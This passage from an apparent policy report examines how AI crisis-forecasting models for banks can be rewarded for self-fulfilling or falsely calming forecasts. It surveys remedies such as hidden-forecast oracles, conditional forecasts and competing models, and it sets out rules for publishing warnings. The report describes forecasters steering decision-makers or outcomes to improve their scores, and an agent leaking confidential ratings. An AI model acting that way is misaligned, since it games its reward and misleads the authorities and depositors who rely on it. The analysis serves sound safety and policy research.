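If the report changes q, the forecaster can also reduce the second part by making the outcome more certain. An honest 50% forecast of an event that could go either way has an expected score of 0.25. A 99% forecast that makes the event 99% likely has a much better expected score of 0.0099. Even an inaccurate 99% forecast does better than the honest 50% if it raises the chance above about 74.5%. For example, if it raises the chance to only 80%, its expected score is 0.196.

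Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that they all give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. One of them is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI model forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their response function is

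R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The table applies the Brier score to it.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are correct. Forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, although a run on the bank is unlikely after the first and very likely after the second. A forecast of 100% scores best, even though it is wrong and makes a run almost certain.

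The Brier score doesn't always favour alarm. For the earlier lender with nervous depositors, the correct forecast of 12.5% has an expected score of 0.109, but a forecast of zero gets a better score of 0.05. For the lender whose owners add capital, the best-scoring forecast is 27.5%, which overstates the risk but helps to reduce it. Both lenders will probably survive, so the score improves when failure becomes less likely. Most banks are in this position in most years, and for them training for accuracy is more likely to produce false calm than a self-fulfilling alarm. An alarm scores better when a bank is so fragile that a warning would make its failure nearly certain.

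### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the honest report gets the best score when the forecast can't affect the event. For each such rule, there are cases with a single correct forecast in which some other forecast scores better. This can happen even if people respond only weakly to the forecast. They also show that if the function relating the forecast to the event's probability is smooth and chosen at random, then under fairly mild conditions there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is both correct and strictly between 0% and 100%.

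For the Brier score, the size of the error follows a simple rule. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

p − R(p) = s(p − 0.5)

where s is the slope of the response function, or how many points the actual chance rises for each point added to the forecast. With a slope of 0.2, the error can reach 10 percentage points. For example, if the correct forecast is 87.5%, the best-scoring one is 100%, and the actual chance is then 90%. With a slope of 0.5, the error can reach 25 points.

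Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. They measured the error in each case as the square root of the sum of the squared errors for the five outcomes. The average error was 0.10, and half of the errors were between about 0.04 and 0.14. These figures show that large errors are possible without extreme assumptions, but the researchers invented the responses, so a central bank can't use the results to estimate how strongly its own depositors would react.

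For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as one likes, but no scoring rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no events, the rule must punish the same small error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might make smaller errors near 67% than near 50%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a particular theoretical model that includes audits.

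### Whether training finds the forecasts that score best

Ordinary training moves a forecast toward the recorded outcome, treating that outcome as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that if training settles on a forecast, that forecast will be correct, because the calculation doesn't reward changing the outcome. As in the earlier S-shaped example, the starting point determines which of several correct forecasts training reaches. In the newspaper example, any starting forecast above 60% leads to 90%, so a poor first estimate could produce a self-fulfilling alarm even though nothing in the training favors alarms.

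People can also make a forecast more accurate by changing their behavior, without any retraining of the AI. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because people took two boxes more often. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a forecast can help make itself true even if the AI doesn't aim for that, though the game is very different from a real event such as a bank run.

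Choosing between models by their accuracy can favour those that influence outcomes, even when the training of each model doesn't. Suppose a central bank tries two models on similar groups of banks, which respond to published forecasts as in the newspaper example. One model forecasts a 10% chance of a run for every bank, and the other forecasts 100%. The second gets the better Brier score, so a central bank that looked only at scores would keep it. Officials would notice that nearly all the banks in the second group had suffered runs, but smaller differences between models would be much harder to spot.

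In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when a learning system behaves as if it weren't there. They warn that a change in the training method can make the system act on it. Hudson says one such change is training many models side by side and keeping the most successful. The BIS researchers tested their models on past data, where publication had no effect, so choosing between models on those results would not reward them for influencing outcomes. An authority risks rewarding that influence when it chooses between models by their record after publication.

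A capable system might also choose a forecast because of its effects. Reinforcement learning, which has a model try different answers and strengthens those that get more reward, could encourage this. If a model sometimes published 10% and sometimes 100% in the newspaper example, the 100% forecasts would score higher on average, and training would make them more common. Oesterheld and colleagues confirm that standard reinforcement learning methods optimise for the best-scoring forecast rather than the correct one.

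Developers already train forecasting systems this way. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a live environment that rewards AI agents according to real-world outcomes. *AlphaBet* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to language models that forecast events, and proves that its training objective favours accurate forecasts. The proof assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecasts. This assumption is reasonable for questions already settled or forecasts that nobody acts on, but not for official warnings.

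Hudson's experiment shows what can happen when training does reward influence. Small neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose one. The networks became very accurate about the chosen actions because their forecasts had steered the decision-maker toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Because Hudson deliberately built the reward for influence into the training, the experiment can't show whether a language model trained on real outcomes would learn the same strategy. The case for unintended drift is stronger, since drift requires only retraining and a public that reacts to warnings.

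### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody sees

One remedy is to reward a model only when its forecast could not have affected anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Some answers, chosen at random, are hidden from people. For these, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people see. Its best strategy is therefore to say what would happen if nobody read the answer, hence the name "counterfactual oracle". Like sealed forecasts in a trial, the hidden answers test the model, but they also train it.

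Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct for that company, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

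Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an oracle describes the wrong world, because anyone reading the answer knows that somebody has read it. The objection is fair for a depositor, who needs to know the risk after everyone else has seen the warning. It is weaker for supervisors and owners, who need to know what will happen if they do nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want answers that help us prevent them.

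The main difficulty for a crisis model is that the oracle learns only from hidden forecasts. Suppose a central bank forecasts each year whether each of 1,000 lenders will fail, 1% of them do, and the bank hides 5% of the forecasts. The model would learn from 50 lenders a year, and on average one of them would fail every two years. Hiding more forecasts would speed up learning but withhold more warnings.

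The central bank would also have to say nothing publicly about those lenders until it knew the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a hidden question, because the first may base its answer on the expectation that people will read the second's. A model that updates its forecasts every month creates the same problem. If the central bank hides January's forecast for a lender but publishes February's, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without a warning.

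*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a version in which warnings are hidden only in the simulated world the system uses for planning. A central bank could then publish every warning, but it would have no real cases of hidden warnings to check whether the system had simulated unwarned depositors correctly.

### Training a model to ignore the effects of its answers

Researchers on the Scientist AI project want to build a system that predicts without pursuing goals. *AI Safety* (2026) describes its "consequence-invariant training", in which the system can forecast how an action would change the world but isn't rewarded for causing the change. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds that only the data, the model's design and its starting assumptions should determine the system's answers. If this works, the system will have no incentive to steer outcomes. People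 could still react to an honest forecast, and someone would still have to choose which figure to publish when several would be correct.

Heitzig thinks that choice can let in hidden goals, such as a preference for more predictable worlds, and proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule. In simple cases, one end of the range is the chance of the event if the oracle gives no information, and the other is the figure that repeated correction would reach. For the lender with nervous depositors, the range would be 5% to 12.5% if silence has the same effect as publishing zero.

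On the same assumption, the range for the newspaper's bank would be about 8% to 10%, so readers would not learn that a 90% forecast would also come true. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every correct figure, but its range would be about 8% to 90%, too wide to be much use. Both versions require the model to predict correctly how people would respond, and Heitzig acknowledges that it is hard to score ranges in a way that rewards honesty.

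### Forecasting the result of each possible policy

A model could also give a separate forecast for each way the authority might respond. The lender in the earlier example has a 30% risk of failure unless supervisors step in, which they do when the published risk reaches 20%. No single figure is correct, but the model can correctly forecast 30% if they stay out and 5% if they step in. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that publishing such forecasts does not change their correct values if publication affects the outcome only through the stated condition.

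A public warning about a bank would usually violate that requirement, because depositors react to it whatever the supervisors do. The model would have to forecast the bank's chances of survival for each combination of policy and withdrawals. The policies would also need to be specific. If "emergency lending" could mean any amount for any period, the forecast could still influence the outcome by affecting the size or length of the loan.

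Even with a fixed target, ordinary scoring can reward a false forecast. Suppose a lender has a 50% chance of survival if the central bank lends to it and a 25% chance if the central bank forces a sale. The central bank will choose whichever policy has the higher forecast chance of survival. If the model reports both figures accurately, the central bank lends, and the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model instead reports 20% for lending and 25% for a sale, the central bank forces a sale, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The lender's chance of survival has halved, but the false 20% carries no penalty because nobody observes what would have happened with the loan.

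Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot avoid this problem in general. One of their solutions is to score forecasts in batches, counting only the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency, so that making outcomes more certain earns no credit. In the newspaper example, a forecast of 100% would then score worse than the three correct ones, but 10% and 90% would still tie. The method needs at least two similar cases for each condition, and many more for a reliable result, so it might suit small lenders but not a crisis that happens once in a generation.

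Another solution is to reward the model mainly for how well the chosen policy turns out, with an accuracy bonus too small to change which policy looks best. The authority would first have to put a value on every outcome, including the failure of a large bank.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes having two or more models forecast the result of each policy. Each model's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one model steers the authority toward a more predictable policy, the outcome becomes easier for all of them to forecast, so none gains an advantage.

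Suppose two models advise on the same lender, and the central bank believes the more hopeful forecast for each policy. If the first model reports 20% for lending and the second honestly reports 50%, the central bank lends. The first model's expected Brier score is then 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first loses by 0.09. If both report 20%, the central bank forces a sale and they tie. Either could then win by 0.09 by reporting 50% instead. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition can make honest forecasting the best strategy for the chosen action.

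In Hudson's experiment, networks that competed in this way became more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced the steering in networks that had already learned it, and did so faster and further than removing the reward for influence, at least when the competing forecasts differed slightly.

The proof assumes that all the models have the same information. In practice they may also share mistakes. A model gains by correcting its competitors' mistakes, but only if it can detect them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. On average, the models overestimated the chance of a yes answer by 7 to 14 percentage points, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This correlation overstates how much their mistakes overlap, because all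 three models were compared with the same outcomes. For example, two models that sensibly forecast 50% for every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, if models from different companies all overestimate the danger to a bank, scoring them against each other will not reveal the error.

Competition also gives only a weak incentive to be honest about policies that the authority doesn't choose. Hudson proposes that the authority choose at random some of the time, but only among policies it would be willing to adopt. A central bank could toss a coin between two rescue plans it considers about equally good. But it could hardly let a large bank fail just to test a forecast, so the model's estimate of what would happen without a rescue would go unscored.

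## Rules for who publishes, what and when

However a central bank trains its model, officials must decide how to respond to its warnings. Suppose the model's estimate of a lender's chance of failing within a year jumps from 2% to 12%. Officials then face at least seven decisions, and existing law settles only a few of them.

### From a model's alarm to a public statement

The modeling staff start with validation, checking whether the jump is real. They look for a broken data feed or a strange price in a thinly traded option. They can also run Monday's version of the model on Tuesday's data. If it still gives 2%, the jump came from a change in the model rather than in the lender.

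A supervisor who can read the lender's loan files then decides whether to accept the estimate, and judges whether the lender could pay everyone if its depositors stayed. The supervisor has to make the second judgment before a run starts, because a run would destroy much of the evidence. The supervisor should also write down the reasons, or nobody will be able to tell later whether the model or a person made the decision.

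Officials then choose whom to warn. It makes sense to start with the lender's owners and the central bank's lending staff, because they can reduce the danger, while most depositors can only withdraw their money.

Officials should decide on any supporting action before they write anything for the public, because the action changes what they can truthfully say. "This lender has a 12% chance of failing" and "this lender needs $400 million, which its owners will provide by Friday" might describe the same lender, but the second gives depositors a reason to keep their money there.

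The warning has to state the period the forecast covers and how uncertain it is. "Elevated risk" leaves out that 88 out of 100 such lenders would survive the year. The Federal Reserve has a similar worry about its stress tests and emphasizes that its scenarios are not forecasts, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

A Friday evening release gives officials a weekend to arrange help before markets open, though customers can now move money all weekend through instant-payment systems. A fixed schedule keeps the release date itself from alarming anyone, but a failing lender may collapse before the next scheduled report.

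The last decision is how to correct a false warning. Suppose the staff discover on Wednesday that a supplier had recorded the lender's bad loans in the wrong currency. A retraction works only if few depositors have left. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 depositors, officials could still truthfully call it sound after 30 withdrawals. After 60, those who waited would get only 0.74 each, and officials could say only that the bank had been sound before the warning. The staff should also record in the training data that the warning was a false alarm, so that the retrained model doesn't treat the alarm's effects as signs of weakness in the lender.

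### Europe's rules for private and public warnings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) sets out the clearest legal procedure for official warnings. It created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), chaired by the president of the European Central Bank, to watch for dangers to the whole financial system.

The ESRB's General Board has 37 votes, most of them held by the governors of national central banks. It can issue a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, but needs two-thirds of the votes cast to make the warning public. If all 37 vote, issuing a warning takes 19 votes and publishing it takes 25, so 13 opponents can keep a warning private.

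Under Article 16, the ESRB sends warnings to bodies that can act on them, such as a member state, a national supervisor or the ECB. It also sends them in confidence to the European Parliament, the Council of member states' ministers and the European Commission. It can add a recommendation with a deadline. Under Article 17, whoever receives a recommendation must report what they did or justify doing nothing. Those who receive only a warning don't have to respond.

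Under Article 18, the General Board decides case by case whether to publish a warning. It must tell the Council early enough for ministers to react, and must tell the addressees before it publishes. The addressees have the right to publish a reply. If the General Board decides against publication, they must keep the warning confidential.

The ESRB would be poorly placed to warn about the lender in the example, because under Article 8 its members generally can't reveal confidential information except in a summary that doesn't identify individual institutions. The procedure suits a warning about a country's housing market much better.

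It is also slow. The General Board adopted a warning about the EU's financial system on 22 September 2022 and published it on 29 September. Basak and Zhou's alert, which is meant to stop depositors from leaving, might have to come within hours. But advance notice gives officials time to prepare, and the right of reply lets a government point out a mistake the ESRB's staff missed.

The regulation sets out who votes and who is told the result, but it has no rule about validating the model behind a warning. The General Board would follow the same steps if a language model had produced the estimate.

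### What American regulators keep secret

US supervisors grade every bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The grades are called CAMELS ratings, after the initials. The bank's directors learn the rating, but federal rules forbid them to publish it. The FDIC publishes how many banks have one of the two worst ratings, and their total assets, without naming them. Readers can sometimes still work out which bank is in trouble if it is large. If the total jumps by $90 billion in one quarter, they can look for a troubled bank of about that size.

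In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the Federal Reserve to publish the name of each discount window borrower and the amount borrowed, but only about two years after the loan. A bank that borrowed in early January 2026 and one that borrowed in late March will both appear around the end of March 2028. Borrowers on the 1932 lists had only weeks before their names were published. The two-year delay doesn't fully protect borrowers, because a bank with listed shares may have to reveal heavy borrowing in its own accounts much sooner.

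Secret warnings don't always work. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its managers knew about the problems, but its depositors didn't. Publishing the findings a year earlier might have forced the managers to act, but it might also have started the run on the bank sooner.

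### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's stress tests

The annual stress test is the main exception to this secrecy, because the Federal Reserve names each large bank and publishes its model-based result. The result helps set the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold against a downturn. The 2026 test covered 32 banks (*Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

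Banks had long complained that they could see their stress test results but not the full models. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised changes, and banking groups sued it the same month to get more access. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing the models and taking comments on them. Under the proposed calendar, as set out by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before the test, final scenarios by 15 February and full documentation of the models by 15 May.

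*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Each year the public can now comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The board will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The averaging will begin in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level of those requirements.

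Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size, because the yearly change in a two-year average is half the gap between the newest result and the one from two years before. But averaging also means that a bank's buffer takes longer to reflect a change in its risk. If the bank's results imply a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next, it will have to hold only 4% after the second test.

Supporters of the reform argue mainly from accountability. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a proper appeals process, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). SIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, and other industry groups welcomed the extra disclosure in a letter, calling it critical to meeting the Federal Reserve's legal obligations. A governor who backed the proposals said in a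 statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that transparency would give people confidence in the test's fairness and that public feedback would improve the models. These are serious arguments, since a bank that must hold billions of dollars because of a modeling error should be able to find the error.

Michael Barr cast the only votes against the proposal and the final rules. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would use the published details to game the test. Suppose the model projects that a type of loan would lose 4% in a recession, while banks privately expect 7%. A bank that moves $50 billion into those loans from others that really would lose 4% adds $1.5 billion to its likely recession losses without changing its test result.

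Barr also expected banks to object only to the parts of the models that seemed too harsh, which would gradually weaken the test. The credit, market and operational risk models proposed in 2025 would already have raised projected capital by about $115 billion had the Federal Reserve used them in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the proposal, changes to the model that projects banks' revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last because that model relies partly on the banking industry's own estimates.

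He also objected that banks might neglect their own risk models and rely on the official ones, a result he called a "model monoculture". If banks then crowded into the same favorably treated assets, the test itself would create a new risk.

Consulting the public has already delayed the update of banks' capital buffers. In February 2026 the board froze the buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that the freeze left the buffers at outdated levels and that the board should have used the 2026 test to set them.

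Outside the board, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the averaging plan for giving banks more certainty about their requirements. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to Banking Dive. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital and instead make it a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

Barr's strongest point seems to be that the Federal Reserve can't take the details back if the comments show that disclosure was a mistake. The details will stay useful to banks until the models change substantially. He also noted that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but included no estimate of its effect on capital. Gaming is a greater concern with an AI model that rates banks, because a bank with a copy could try thousands of small changes to its balance sheet and keep whichever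 one most improved its rating. Letting independent experts inspect the model under a duty of secrecy would catch many errors without giving banks a copy, though it wouldn't satisfy a bank that wants to check its own result.

### SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI

In April 2026 three US banking regulators issued new guidance on how banks should manage their models, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The regulators describe it as a set of sound principles, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank simply for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of its models.

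The guidance recommends that banks usually validate a model before its first use, keep an inventory of models and monitor their performance. It also calls for "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence to force changes examine the model critically.

Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't apply to a language model that reads central bank warnings for a bank's treasurer, or to an agent that moves the bank's cash in response. It still covers other AI models, such as a random forest that the bank uses to predict deposit withdrawals.

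Regulators still expect banks to cover these systems in their general risk management, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out. But that leaves each bank to decide what validation means for a system that may give different answers to the same question. The regulators planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, but had not done so by 9 July, when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) came out.

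Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 is a poor fit for forecasts that change outcomes. It recommends comparing a model's output with what happened and considering recalibration if the two persistently differ. If published warnings saved the lenders they covered, following this advice could mean correcting a model that had been right. More usefully, the guidance cautions that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and may call for further analysis. That caution applies, for example, to publishing the output of a model that staff validated only for internal use.

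SR 26-2 is addressed to banks, so it places no duties on the authorities that issued it. The closest equivalents for an authority's own models are the Federal Reserve's stress test policy, which includes principles such as independence and conservatism, and the new annual comment process. Neither covers a model that the Federal Reserve might use to issue warnings. More general rules on government AI may apply. For instance, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before use and keep people overseeing them, but the office did not write it with market-moving forecasts in mind.

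### Five ways to release a warning

An authority that accepts its model's estimate can release it in several ways, and can combine them.

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | The lender can act before depositors worry | The lender may do too little | US supervisory findings |
| Aggregate warning | The public learns of a danger without a named target | Savers may guess wrongly which banks are weak | Financial stability reports |
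| Named warning | Depositors and investors can tell weak banks from sound ones | It can start a run | Federal Reserve stress tests |
| Delayed release | Outsiders can check officials' decisions | It comes too late to help depositors | Discount window loans |
| Release with support | Depositors have a reason to stay | Taxpayers or the insurance fund may lose money | The 2009 stress test |

An aggregate warning becomes more like a named one as the group it covers shrinks. If officials announce that three of the country's 100 mid-sized lenders are in danger, a depositor at one of the 100 faces a 3% chance that their lender is among the three. If officials say the three are among 20 lenders in one region, the chance for a depositor at one of those 20 is 15%. At the example bank, withdrawing made sense once a depositor put the chance of a general run above about 6%. A depositor who expected a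 run on every endangered lender would keep their money in the bank after the first announcement but withdraw it after the second.

The right kind of support depends on whether the bank is solvent, so the supervisor's review has to come first. Suppose all 100 depositors at the example bank demand their money, and the central bank lends the bank the 80 it lacks in cash. Sound loans will return 104 at maturity, enough to repay the central bank, but if the bank is the one with bad loans, they will return only 72 and the central bank will lose 8. An insolvent bank needs new capital or an orderly closure that protects insured deposits. A promise of support can also encourage banks to take more risk, which is a reason to make owners bear the first losses.

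For most model alarms, a private warning is the best first step, because a false alarm then does little harm and the people who hear it can reduce the danger. A named public warning is hard to justify unless support is ready at the same time. An exception might be a clearly insolvent bank that is still taking uninsured deposits from new customers, but supervisors should usually close such a bank rather than publish its estimated chance of failure.

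### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The best argument for secrecy is that a supervisor can often fix a problem that the public can only make worse. If the lender with the 12% estimate has sound loans, its owners may need just a few weeks to raise capital. Secrecy also helps supervisors get information, since managers will admit less if they expect their admissions to appear in a newspaper. It seems to have helped New York's state banks keep their deposits in 1933.

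But a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it on any given day. Ten people would have about a 90% chance of keeping the secret for ten days, while 200 people would have only about a 14% chance. A leak is also worse than an announcement in that it reaches the public without any promise of support.

Secrecy favors insiders as well. Securities law restricts insiders from selling the bank's shares based on a secret rating, but it doesn't clearly stop a company that gets a tip from moving its deposits. If the bank then fails, uninsured depositors who got no tip bear the losses. Those depositors, and others who read about them, may stop believing the authority when it says another bank is safe.

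The lack of outside scrutiny may do the most damage over time. Nobody outside the authority can tell whether a secret model raises too many false alarms or consistently misjudges small lenders. Inspectors general investigate costly US bank failures, as the Treasury's did with IndyMac, but these investigations cover only banks that failed, and leave out lenders that a private warning saved and lenders that raised expensive capital because of a false alarm.

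Delayed release could answer much of this objection. After two years, a central bank could publish aggregate figures on how many private warnings it sent, what its model had estimated and how many of the warned lenders failed. It could let an outside auditor see the individual cases sooner. Neither step would help a depositor who lost money in the meantime, so secrecy is easiest to defend where deposit insurance is generous.

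### Controls specific to AI

Most of the rules above would apply whether a person or a model produced the warning. Warnings from a model need some extra controls because the model can revise its estimate every minute and change without its users noticing, and anyone who gains access can query it.

| Control | Already in force | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic publication | The ESRB must vote on each public warning | A general ban covering central banks and supervisors |
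| Logged versions | SR 26-2 recommends documentation for banks' models, except generative and agentic AI | Full logs for authorities' own models |
| Limits on access | Secrecy rules for officials and staff | Specific limits on AI providers and agents |
| A test of likely reactions | No requirement in the rules above | A test before any named or unusual warning |

Requiring a person to approve each release is the simplest control, but it can become a formality. An official who receives 50 alerts a day and approves 49 of them is unlikely to examine the next one closely. Under a rule in the EU's AI Act that was due to apply from August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A central bank that reviews its reports would normally qualify for that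 exception, so readers might not learn that a model wrote the warning.

A useful log would record the exact version of the model, its inputs and its instructions, as well as the records of output and review that Mustacchi proposes. The version matters because the ECB's researchers found with SPOT that switching language models can greatly change the number of crisis triggers identified in the same articles. If a provider replaced one version with another without notice, a central bank without a log might mistake the resulting change in the number of triggers for a real change in risk.

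Limits on access should cover AI systems as well as people. A staff member who pastes a draft warning into an outside chatbot has sent it to another company. An AI agent with permission to read the central bank's files could include the lender's rating in a summary for someone who isn't allowed to see it. It is safest to run the model on the authority's own systems and give each person or agent access only to the cases they are handling.

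Before releasing a warning, an authority could show different versions of it to small groups of savers and to several language models acting as treasury agents, then count how many would move money. Staff would have to replace the bank's name with an invented one and change any identifying details, or the test itself could cause a leak. The test could catch wording that an agent reads as an order to sell. Like the surveys of savers, it would miss depositors' worry about what other depositors will do.
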